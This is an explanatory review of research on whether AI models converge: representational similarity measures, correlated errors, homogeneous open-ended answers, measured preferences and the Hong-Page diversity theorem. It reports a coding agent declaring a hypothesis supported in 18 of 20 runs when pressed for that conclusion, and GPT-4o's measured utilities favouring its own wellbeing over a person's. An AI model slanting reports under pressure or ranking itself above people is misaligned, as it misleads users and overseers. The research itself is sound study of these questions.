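The argument from tasks works only if the systems have roughly the same tasks. A protein predictor and a self-driving car could each have a thousand tasks and share almost none. Huh and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to systems that must do many tasks well. They add that special-purpose systems may need their own shortcuts, particularly if energy and computing become scarce, which is close to the argument for lasting diversity.

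They also give a mathematical version for an idealised world, in which each sense gives every event its own distinct observation and loses nothing. Certain learners give two observations similar codes to the extent that they occur close together more often than chance predicts. The exact quantity is the *pointwise mutual information*,

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ].

Suppose a and b each make up 1% of observations. If they were unrelated, they would make up 0.01% of the pairs that occur close together. If they actually make up 0.5%, the ratio is 50 and the PMI is about 3.9. In this world, a camera and a microphone put different labels on the same events, so the PMI of any two events is the same for both, and the two learners end up with the same table of similarities. As a check, Huh and colleagues worked out how similar colours are from how often they occur together,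 once in text and once in images. Both arrangements roughly matched human judgements of which colours look alike.

No real sense is lossless. Touch conveys a ball's shape but not its colour, and it is hard to imagine a photograph that conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations are alike but finds the Platonic explanation unmotivated, and points out that the PMI is the same for every sense because the proof assumes lossless senses. For real senses, Huh and colleagues suggest the weaker claim that two representations can be alike only up to a limit set by how much information their inputs share.

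### Two ways to measure likeness

To compare how two models represent the world, researchers need items that both models can process. For a vision model and a language model, they use captioned photographs, giving the photograph to the vision model and the caption to the language model.

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* compares only the k items closest to each item in the two models. For example, if k = 3 and the items nearest to item 1 are 2, 5 and 7 in one model and 2, 7 and 9 in the other, the lists share 2 and 7, so the overlap for item 1 is 2/3. The score is the average overlap over all items. With n items, two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, or about 1% for 10 neighbours and 1,024 items.

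To compare two models using *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), a researcher makes a table for each model of the similarity between every pair of items, then shifts each table so that its rows and columns average zero. CKA measures how close the two tables are to being proportional, and it equals 1 when they are exactly proportional. Rotating a whole representation, or enlarging all of it equally, does not change CKA.

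The two measures can disagree. Suppose one model places four items along a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and another places them at 0, 1, 3 and 100. Each item has the same neighbours in the same order, so the overlap is perfect for any k, but the CKA is only 0.86.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

Part of the original evidence came from 78 vision models that differed in design, objective and training data. The models that could do more of a standard set of visual tasks also agreed more on which images were nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, and found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. Longer captions increased the agreement, as we would expect if agreement is limited by how much information the captions and images share.

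But the overlap reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues don't settle whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. One of their comparisons also suggests that specialising a model can make it less like others. CLIP, a vision model trained on images together with text, matched language models more closely than other vision models did, but the match weakened after CLIP was fine-tuned to sort images into fixed categories.

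*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that a thousand images are too few to test the claim. If a collection has only one other picture of a car, a vision model and a language model will both pick it as a car's nearest neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a collection with thousands of cars, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption that names the same make.

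Enlarging the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million reduced the overlap between a vision model and a language model from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between two vision models, or between two language models, remained at 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language models also stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, always holding the nearest 1% of items. So the two kinds of model represent broad categories alike but differ in the finer arrangement within them.

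Short captions explain only part of this disagreement. Adding detail to the captions reduced it until they reached 100 to 250 words, but made little difference after that. Six language models ranked the distances between items of the same category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so the fine arrangement isn't noise. Koepke and colleagues compare the two kinds of model to animals with different senses, such as a tick that relies on warmth and a bat that relies on echoes.

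They also tested 55 language models to see whether the trend had continued since 2024. Newer models that scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agreed more with the vision model. The trend partly continued on two older tests that are closer to plain text prediction.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the collapse occurs at least partly because the larger test measures something different. An item's ten nearest neighbors among 15 million are much closer to it than its ten nearest among a thousand, so models have to agree on much finer distinctions in the larger test. They repeated the experiment with collections of 256 to 16,384 images and found that the overlap changed roughly as a power of the number of images. The last column below is calculated from their median exponents.

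| Models compared | Exponent | Overlap left with 64 times as many images |
|---|---|---|
| Language models with one recipe and different random seeds | −0.01 | 96% |
| Different vision models | −0.21 | 42% |
| A vision model and a language model | −0.57 | 9% |
| Unrelated models (chance) | −1.00 | 1.6% |

Whether or not the original hypothesis is right, these figures suggest that how alike models are depends heavily on what they share. Two models trained with the same recipe agree about equally well on coarse and fine distinctions. Models that take the same kind of input but use different recipes lose over half of their agreement as the test gets finer, and models that take different kinds of input lose nearly all of it.

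### Chance agreement and the search for the best layer

Larger models can appear more alike even when they are not. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. First, the CKA score between unrelated models rises as the models use more numbers to represent each item, relative to the number of items. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so a high best score is more likely to occur by chance. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs.

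Their correction starts by shuffling the captions, so that each photograph has the wrong one, and repeating the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold c that unrelated pairings exceed only about 5% of the time. If the real score s is above the threshold, the calibrated score is

(s − c) / (1 − c),

and otherwise it is zero. Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, the correlation between a pair's CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86, and afterwards it was 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are near which, but that there is little evidence of convergence in the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's pupil.

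Shi and colleagues show that the calibration itself can remove a trend. For example, if a small model has a CKA of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one has a CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, the raw score rises but the calibrated score falls from 0.20 to 0.17. The threshold is close to the highest chance score of any pair of layers, and that pair may not be the one with the best real match. Nearest-neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because every pair of layers has the same chance score.

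They tested four families of language models, measuring the trend as the rank correlation between model size and CKA. Calibrating the best match changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1, from 0.89 to about zero in BLOOMZ, and from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families.

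This reopens the question of overall layout but doesn't settle it in favour of the Platonic representation hypothesis. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. In BLOOMZ, switching to another common way of scaling the numbers before the comparison reversed the trends at the middle layer, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Trends that reverse with such a routine choice, including the neighbour trend that survived calibration, are weak evidence for either side.

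### Shared links and different distances

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA covers all the items and depends on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) therefore objects that Gröger's comparison changed two things at once. The paper adds a measure that covers all the items but ignores exact distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that joins every item into one network, then counts the links that two models share.

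Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this overlap generally increased with model size, even after calibration. They then gave each shared link, and each shared neighbour, less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. For a pair of items at distance d₁ in one model and d₂ in the other, both relative to the model's typical distances, the weight is

exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ),

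where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 with τ = 1, 0.39 with τ = 0.1 and almost zero with τ = 0.01. At these three settings, the models kept on average 83%, 35% and 5.5% of their original agreement on links, and slightly more of their agreement on neighbours. Any stricter test lowers the scores, so the more telling result is that the advantage of larger models faded as well. Video and text models showed the same pattern.

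Shi and colleagues doubt that the network of links measures the overall layout. The network must include the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of those that the models shared. Most of the agreement on links is therefore agreement on nearest neighbours.

They also checked whether vision and language models rank all distances alike and differ only in how they stretch them, as in the example with items at 7 and 100. Once they had allowed for a simple rescaling and shift of the distances, a more flexible stretch explained at most about 0.1% of the disagreement. So the models rank many pairs of items differently by distance.

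### What training adds to the likeness

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that trained language models were less alike than untrained ones, the opposite of what we would expect if learning about one world makes models alike. They compared 14 models on 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average similarity score (CKA) was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models with random weights. Chance could have inflated these scores, because they weren't corrected for it. But the overlap of the five nearest neighbours, for which chance is below 1%, was also lower between trained models, at 0.435 against 0.592.

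All these models are transformers, and they were given the same problems. Even an untrained transformer combines the words of its input in a fixed way, so any of them probably represents similarly worded problems in similar ways. Much of the similarity between language models may therefore come from the design that nearly all developers use. Training may still give the models something in common, by replacing a crude similarity based on wording with a smaller but more useful one based on meaning.

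Usama and Chang also split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They take this to mean that models read a problem the same way but reason about it differently. The drop may also arise because later layers prepare the output, and these models divide text into different sets of tokens. Elsewhere the paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, so the size of the gap seems to depend a lot on how one groups the layers.

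They also found that models were more alike on problems most of them failed (0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They think this is because arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, whereas there are many good ways to answer questions about science or everyday life. This fits the argument that harder requirements leave fewer solutions, but it suggests that the number of solutions varies widely between subjects.

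How alike two networks become also depends on some details of training. Shi and colleagues repeatedly trained a very simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs of runs matched closely in which inputs were neighbours or in the distances between inputs, however much data they had. With the penalty, runs matched reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. So two networks with the same task and plenty of data can differ internally unless something in their training favours one of the many equally good solutions.

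The training objective can matter as much. Shi and colleagues compared training runs of larger image networks under two objectives, both of which teach a network to tell related pictures from unrelated ones. With 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of runs still fell short of the agreement the researchers required, even on neighbours. These networks were small by current standards, but the result counts against the idea that the choice of objective will hardly matter.

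### Systems with other senses and tasks

Nearly all this evidence comes from models of text, photographs and video that people made for other people, choosing what to photograph and what to mention. If people usually photograph cows in fields, a vision model and a language model may both place cows near grass, even though grass isn't part of what makes an animal a cow. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the reported likeness may come from such accidental correlations rather than a shared grasp of reality. Shuffling captions can't rule out this explanation, because the correlations are really present in the data.

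Huh and colleagues suggest that models might also be alike because their makers have similar aims and equipment. Researchers often try to build systems that think as people do, and designs succeed partly because they suit the available chips. This similarity might not last if the aims or the chips changed.

If the case for lasting diversity is right, systems will differ when their environments do. Comparing chatbots can't test this, since their environments are almost the same. *World models*, which predict how their surroundings will change, offer a closer test. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) proposes that any sufficiently capable models of the same environment will converge, because they all have to predict the same events, and reports experiments that support this within limits set by the models' design. This hypothesis covers only models that share an environment,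 so it could hold even if a warehouse robot and a trading program had almost nothing in common.

Robots with touch and movement would be a stronger test. In 2024, Huh and colleagues noted that robotics, unlike work on images and text, had no standard way to represent the state of the world. They also noted that slow, expensive hardware limited the amount and variety of training data. They expected other kinds of data to follow the trend eventually, but the poor agreement between vision and language on fine detail is some reason to doubt this.

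Scientific models offer evidence that doesn't depend on human descriptions, and so far it conflicts. Several groups have trained networks of quite different designs to predict the energies of arrangements of atoms and the forces within them. According to Shi and colleagues, Edamadaka and colleagues (2025) found strong agreement between two such families, Orb-v3 and MACE, when they averaged each model's representation over a whole structure. Li and Walsh (2026) compared single atoms in crystals. The atoms that Orb-v3 represented as most similar to a given atom had almost no overlap with those picked out by several other models, including MACE. The models may represent whole materials alike but individual atoms differently, much as vision and language models both group cars together but differ on which two cars are most alike. The two studies also used different data, so testing this explanation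 would require comparing the same models on the same crystals, both by structure and by atom.

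## Whether different models make the same mistakes and hold the same values

Two models can represent their inputs in similar ways and still give different answers. A hospital that uses one model to check another cares mainly about the answers, and researchers can compare those without looking inside either model.

### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Good models often agree simply because both are right. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of yes/no questions right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 85%, then

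corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53.

A score of 0 means two models agree no more often than they would if their errors were independent, and 1 means they always agree. Without this correction for chance, the less similar of two pairs of models can appear to be the more similar. For example, two models that are each right on 95% of questions would agree on 90.5% by chance, so if they agree on 92%, their corrected agreement is only 0.16.

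*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapts this formula to multiple-choice questions. The adapted version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a model that narrowly prefers A to B counts as close to one that narrowly prefers B to A.

The correction doesn't account for some questions being harder than others. Suppose both models always get half of the questions right, and each independently has a 60% chance of getting each remaining question right. Each still scores 80% overall, but they agree on 76% of the questions, and their corrected agreement is 0.25. A modest positive corrected agreement may therefore mean only that the same questions are hard for both models.

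### Shared wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public collections of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both answer a question incorrectly.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
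| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models, but it is hard to believe they are independent.

Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. After allowing for these factors, agreement was also about 5 points higher on HuggingFace and 13.5 points higher on Helm when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

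Comparing models' shared mistakes with random wrong answers can overstate how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 70% of those who miss a question choose one option, and the other two wrong options get 15% each, two independent models that both miss it will choose the same wrong answer about 54% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is. This shows whether two models are unusually alike, but it doesn't count mistakes that all models tend to make, because those are included in the baseline.

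Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions and compared the models' ratings with human ones. The models' errors were strongly correlated here too. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since a person who marks one CV too harshly makes every model look too generous on it.

In a simulation, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable, so the 20% may reflect shared good judgement as well as shared errors.

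### Whether better models share more errors

Goel and colleagues tested this on 130 models, using two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. This excluded pairs in which a company built one model from another of its own, but not pairs in which one model was trained on the other's answers. Corrected agreement was higher in the more accurate groups. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

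Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of four-option questions, and the models' real errors are independent and evenly spread. Two models that each know the true answer 60% of the time will then agree on 37% of the questions where both are marked wrong, barely above the 33% expected by chance. That figure rises to 55% for models that know the answer 80% of the time, and to 91% for models that know it 95% of the time. This is because, as models improve, a growing share of the answers marked wrong are actually correct.

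*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked whether mistakes in the answer key explained shared errors on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. An audit flagged the key as possibly wrong for 5.5% of the items, but removing those items changed the average error per item by only 5.3%. Wrong keys were not the main cause of shared errors on these questions, though a multiple-choice test needs its own audit.

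In one set of questions in the same paper, errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. In the set with the lowest correlations, the figures were 0.73 and 0.37. Using different models therefore added some independence. However, models from different families were not detectably more independent than models from the same family.

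Newer and more capable models also share errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.38 between 15 leading models on a hard test and 0.46 on an easier mix of questions. All 15 failed together on about 3% of the questions in each set, more often than the correlations between pairs would suggest, and this remained true with only one model per provider. But 3% is only 22 questions, few enough to check by hand.

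*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies models as judges that choose the better of two answers. On one standard test, leading judges were more accurate than open-weight ones, but shared more of their remaining errors. The correlation between the errors of leading judges from different companies was 0.42, close to the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading judge and an open-weight one. This supports the trend that Goel and colleagues found, although the experiment doesn't identify its cause.

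On a second test, about safety, the leading judges chose the answer that human labellers had marked as better only 68% of the time, yet their errors were still correlated at 0.41. Part of this correlation could arise because the models judge safety by similar standards, which differ from those of the labellers.

The highest figure comes from forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. The meaning of 0.77 depends on how error is defined. If it is the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for events that happen and 0 for those that don't, the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts, so errors can correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. For example, if half of the events happen and two forecasters independently pick probabilities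 at random, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.84. The human figures are a useful comparison only if they come from similar questions scored in the same way.

### Questions with no right answer

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked whether models also give similar answers when many answers would be equally good. In their main comparison, 25 models each gave 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests, which were based on what people had asked chatbots. They turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity between two models was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, with 1 as the maximum. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several identical phrases to advertise the same imaginary phone cases.

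In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that Jiang and colleagues used a weak baseline, the similarity of about 0.11 between responses to unrelated requests. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be much more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues selected answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", and found that even these had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

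Some of the effect remained. Jiang's pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found the river metaphor in 90% of the original responses about time that they could obtain, and in 80% of a new set from 15 newer models. But people have compared time to a river for a very long time, so the models may just be repeating a common human choice. Neither group had a reliable set of human answers to compare with the models' answers.

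In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers, which can be compared without measuring similarity of meaning. Each model was given 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 18 of the 20 categories for which figures on people exist, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. This is the best evidence that models are unusually alike in their open-ended answers, although one-word answers are very different from longer writing such as novels.

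Parikh measures, in bits, how surprising each model's answers are given the other models' answers. Each extra bit means the answers are half as likely among the other models. Models from the leading American companies average 1.54 bits, and models that enthusiasts fine-tuned to have a particular character average 2.50. So unusual fine-tuning seems to make models less alike. But most of the highest scorers moved back towards the common answers when Parikh had them give only their likeliest one, so they differ mainly in how widely they sample and less in their likeliest answers.

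Models haven't steadily become more alike on this test. Later models from the main developers tend to give more common answers, but across all the models this trend disappears when Parikh compares models of the same tier. The newest generation of Claude models has moved toward less common answers.

The wording of a prompt also affects how often models give the same idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever most models would say, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers they could classify to about 35%. But they could classify fewer of the answers to these prompts, and they found no clear increase in the number of different ideas.

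### Where the likeness comes from

Models can resemble each other because they give correct answers, because they learned from the same text, or because their developers used similar *post-training*, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Correct answers can't fully explain the resemblance, because models also give the same wrong answers and name the same tree when asked to name any tree.

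Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, report the most useful experiment for separating the other two causes. They fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors were about the five test topics or used the comparisons that models usually make for them. The fine-tuned model still had a favourite comparison for four of the five topics, so it had probably learned these favourites before fine-tuning.

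Fortier and colleagues then added one example about each topic. When the example used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers, depending on the topic. When the example compared time to food ("Time is a sandwich"), the model did not adopt it and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. Five to seven copies of a food metaphor, however, were enough to teach it. Their conclusion that fine-tuning can reveal and strengthen a preference but not introduce one therefore holds for a single example, but not for repeated examples.

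Two other results fit this account. Fortier and colleagues found that base models also favour particular answers when prompted in certain ways. Parikh compared saved versions of open models from different stages of post-training and found that the first stage, which uses examples of instructions and answers, moved them furthest towards the common answers. Post-training therefore has a large effect even if the preferences start before it.

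Post-training reduces the variety of a model's answers more for some developers than for others. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) collected ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped those with similar meanings. The base version of Qwen3-14B averaged 9.3 groups per question, and the version with post-training averaged 3.6. But assistants from the Mistral and LLaMA families averaged 7.9 and 7.3. These figures measure variety within one model, and two repetitive models could still give different answers from each other.

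The same limitation applies to Fortier's fine-tuning experiment, which shows where one base model's preferences came from but not why other companies' models share them. The obvious explanation is that the models learned from much the same text, but they don't usually favour the most common word in it. Parikh found that their favourite was the most frequent word among the answers given in only 14 of 96 categories. A proper test would train base models on separate collections of text and give them identical post-training, then use the same text with different post-training. Kim's comparison of companies and architectures can't replace this test, because models from different companies may have learned from the same text.

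### Varied methods and consistent results

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found that AI systems don't analyse data in one standard way, despite all this sameness. They asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, a question that 73 human research teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent worked through the whole project 20 times without help or any memory of earlier attempts.

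Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per attempt, Codex about 18, and a sample of the human teams about 16. The agents varied the statistical method, the countries and how they measured immigration. Yet their estimates mostly resembled the human teams' estimates, and all three groups most often found no clear effect.

An agent with strong preferences on individual choices can still produce varied projects. Suppose an analysis involves 20 yes/no decisions, and the agent makes its favourite choice on each one 90% of the time. Two attempts will agree on 82% of the decisions on average, but they will match on all 20 only about 2% of the time. A one-word answer involves a single choice, so the agent's favourite is much easier to see.

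Even agents that are not much alike can also get consistent results because they are correct, or at least because they share the same evidence. If the data contain no strong effect, most sensible methods will fail to find one, whoever uses them.

Alizadeh and colleagues also found some of the sameness expected from the other studies. They measured the overlap between two analyses as the number of choices they shared, divided by the number that appeared in either. The typical overlap was 0.55 between Codex and Claude Code, 0.45 between Codex and the human teams, and 0.38 between Claude Code and the human teams. Codex's analyses overlapped with one another by 0.70, compared with 0.45 for the human teams' analyses. So whether Codex matched human diversity depends on the measure. The study covered only one research question, and others may leave less room for variety.

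Two agents with similar abilities and estimates can respond very differently to pressure for a particular conclusion. Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code and Codex to select the defensible results that best supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 attempts, up from 2. Codex went only from 3 to 5.

### Measured preferences

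Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models converge in what they prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the choice. From the choices, they estimated a *utility* for each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model prefers. The model's probability of choosing x over y is

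P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies from one choice to the next, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

The utilities of more capable models were much more similar to each other. Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because the models learned from overlapping text, but they didn't test that explanation. Similar post-training could have the same effect.

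Part of the measured convergence may come from a fall in noise, not from preferences becoming more alike. Larger models gave more consistent answers, and the largest almost never had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Suppose the true correlation between two models' preferences is always 0.8. If half of the variation in each model's measured utilities is noise, the measured correlation will be 0.4. If only a tenth is noise, it will be 0.72.

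Measured preferences also depend on how researchers ask about them. In these forced choices, GPT-4o implicitly valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly. The choices also had no consequences. When the researchers asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time, so the measured utilities predict other answers only moderately well.

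*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) finds more variety by giving 12 models situations in which two values conflict. Even models from the same company disagreed. Cases where OpenAI's models disagreed were 4.6 times as likely as random conflicts to involve a breach of the company's published rules for its models, often because the rules were ambiguous or contradictory. But the researchers had another AI model look for values that each of the 12 expressed distinctively, which makes differences easy to find and may exaggerate them.

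These findings are compatible because two models can rank most outcomes alike and still disagree on close choices. If both value honesty and kindness far above rudeness, their rankings will look similar, but they may disagree about whether to give an honest answer that would hurt someone. An average over hundreds of outcomes gives such cases little weight, although they may be where users most need to know what a model will do.

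Two models could also give identical answers while favoring different AI systems, because some of the outcomes refer to "you". GPT-4o's choices put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and another model that made the same choices would be putting its own wellbeing first, not GPT-4o's.

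## Whether mixed groups do better than copies of one model

If a group of different AI systems outperforms the same number of copies of the best one, users have a reason to keep using several kinds, however cheap copying becomes. A hospital, for example, might pay for three different models to read a scan instead of running the best model three times. But this reason holds only if the gain is worth more than the extra models cost and goes to whoever pays for them.

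### The Hong-Page theorem

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, found that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individual performers. Their main evidence is a computer simulation in which a problem is a ring of 2,000 points with random heights, and higher points are better answers. Each problem solver has a list of three step lengths, such as 3, 7 and 12. It checks the point three steps ahead and moves there if that point is higher, then does the same with seven and twelve, and repeats the list until no step leads higher. In a group, each member starts where the previous one got stuck, and they take turns until nobody can improve.

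*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated the simulation with groups of nine and step lengths from 1 to 12. Random groups reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for groups of the nine best, and did better in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

A group of the best problem solvers does worse than a random group because its members are too alike. On one ring, the nine best used only five different step lengths between them, and all nine used both 4 and 12. Nine random problem solvers use about eleven of the twelve lengths on average, so there are fewer points where all of them get stuck.

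Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain this result. It has four main assumptions:

- No problem solver ever makes an answer worse, and using the same one twice in a row gains nothing.
- Every problem solver sometimes misses the best answer.
- At every answer except the best, at least one problem solver in the pool can move on.
- One problem solver has a higher average score than any other.

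Under the theorem's conditions, there is a group size at which a random group will beat an equally large group of the best performers from a bigger random sample.

Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that the theorem is trivial. Suppose the pool has six problem solvers, of which number 1 is the best, and we can copy each as often as we like. We choose a random group of fifty by throwing a die fifty times, and the group includes all six solvers more than 99.9% of the time. For the other group, we throw the die 10,000 times and keep the fifty best solvers, which are almost certainly all copies of number 1. The random group always reaches the best answer, because some member can improve on any other answer. The fifty copies do no better than number 1 alone. The theorem therefore compares the whole pool with copies of one member, and Thompson thinks it is unsurprising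 that the whole pool does better.

Thompson also found an error in the theorem. If two answers are equally good, some members may only switch between them, so the group can get stuck before reaching the best answer. The theorem must therefore also assume that no two answers are equally good.

She adds that the theorem doesn't apply to hiring, since employers can't clone job applicants. This objection is much weaker for AI, because a company can choose between fifty copies of one model and a mixture. But two of the theorem's assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that several copies of a model do no better than one, but language models choose their words partly at random, so several copies can do better. The second is that a group never makes an answer worse, which it can guarantee only if it can tell which of two answers is better. Most diagnoses are harder to check than a mathematical proof,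 which a computer can verify, so a weak model might persuade the group to drop a correct diagnosis.

### Replies to Thompson

Thompson built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than a typical random group. She concluded that random groups succeed because of their randomness, not their diversity. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replies that her criticisms are "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to whether the theorem is valid, though he values her discussion of randomness.

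*Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, a preprint of the 2019 paper by Grim, Singer and colleagues, reports the opposite result. Groups that repeated as few step lengths as possible beat random groups at every setting tested. The results probably differ because Hong and Page's measure compares lists position by position, so it counts the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different although they contain the same steps.

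Grim and colleagues raise a more serious objection to how people use the theorem. When heights are random, the best performers are mostly lucky, and their scores on one ring correlate at only 0.16 with their scores on another. When neighbouring points have similar heights, the correlation can exceed 0.95, so high scores reflect real skill. On these smoother rings, groups of the best performers usually beat random groups, though often only slightly (0.760 to 0.756 in one comparison). Random groups won again when more step lengths were available.

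In another version, all members search at once, then continue from the best point any of them found. Mixed groups did better than groups of only top performers or only random members. The best groups had about four top performers out of nine.

*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from its own replication that these models can't reliably show when diversity beats ability. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) proposes a theorem in which ability beats diversity. The safest conclusion is that a mixed group can do better under some conditions. Current AI models are more like the problem solvers on smooth rings, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. This favours a group of strong models that differ from one another over a random selection.

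### When competitors share the best system

Sharing the most accurate system can make decisions worse when several organisations choose from the same pool. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

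Suppose one of three candidates is excellent and the other two are equally poor. The algorithm ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. Each firm's evaluator, working independently, ranks her first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, so one of them hires her 80% of the time. If both use their own evaluators, the first firm hires her half the time. Otherwise the second firm chooses between her and one poor candidate, and its evaluator prefers her 65% of the time (50% plus half of 30%). The chance that one of them hires her is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 82.5%.

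| Rankings used | Each firm's chance of hiring her | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 80% |
| Both use their own evaluators | 41% | 82.5% |
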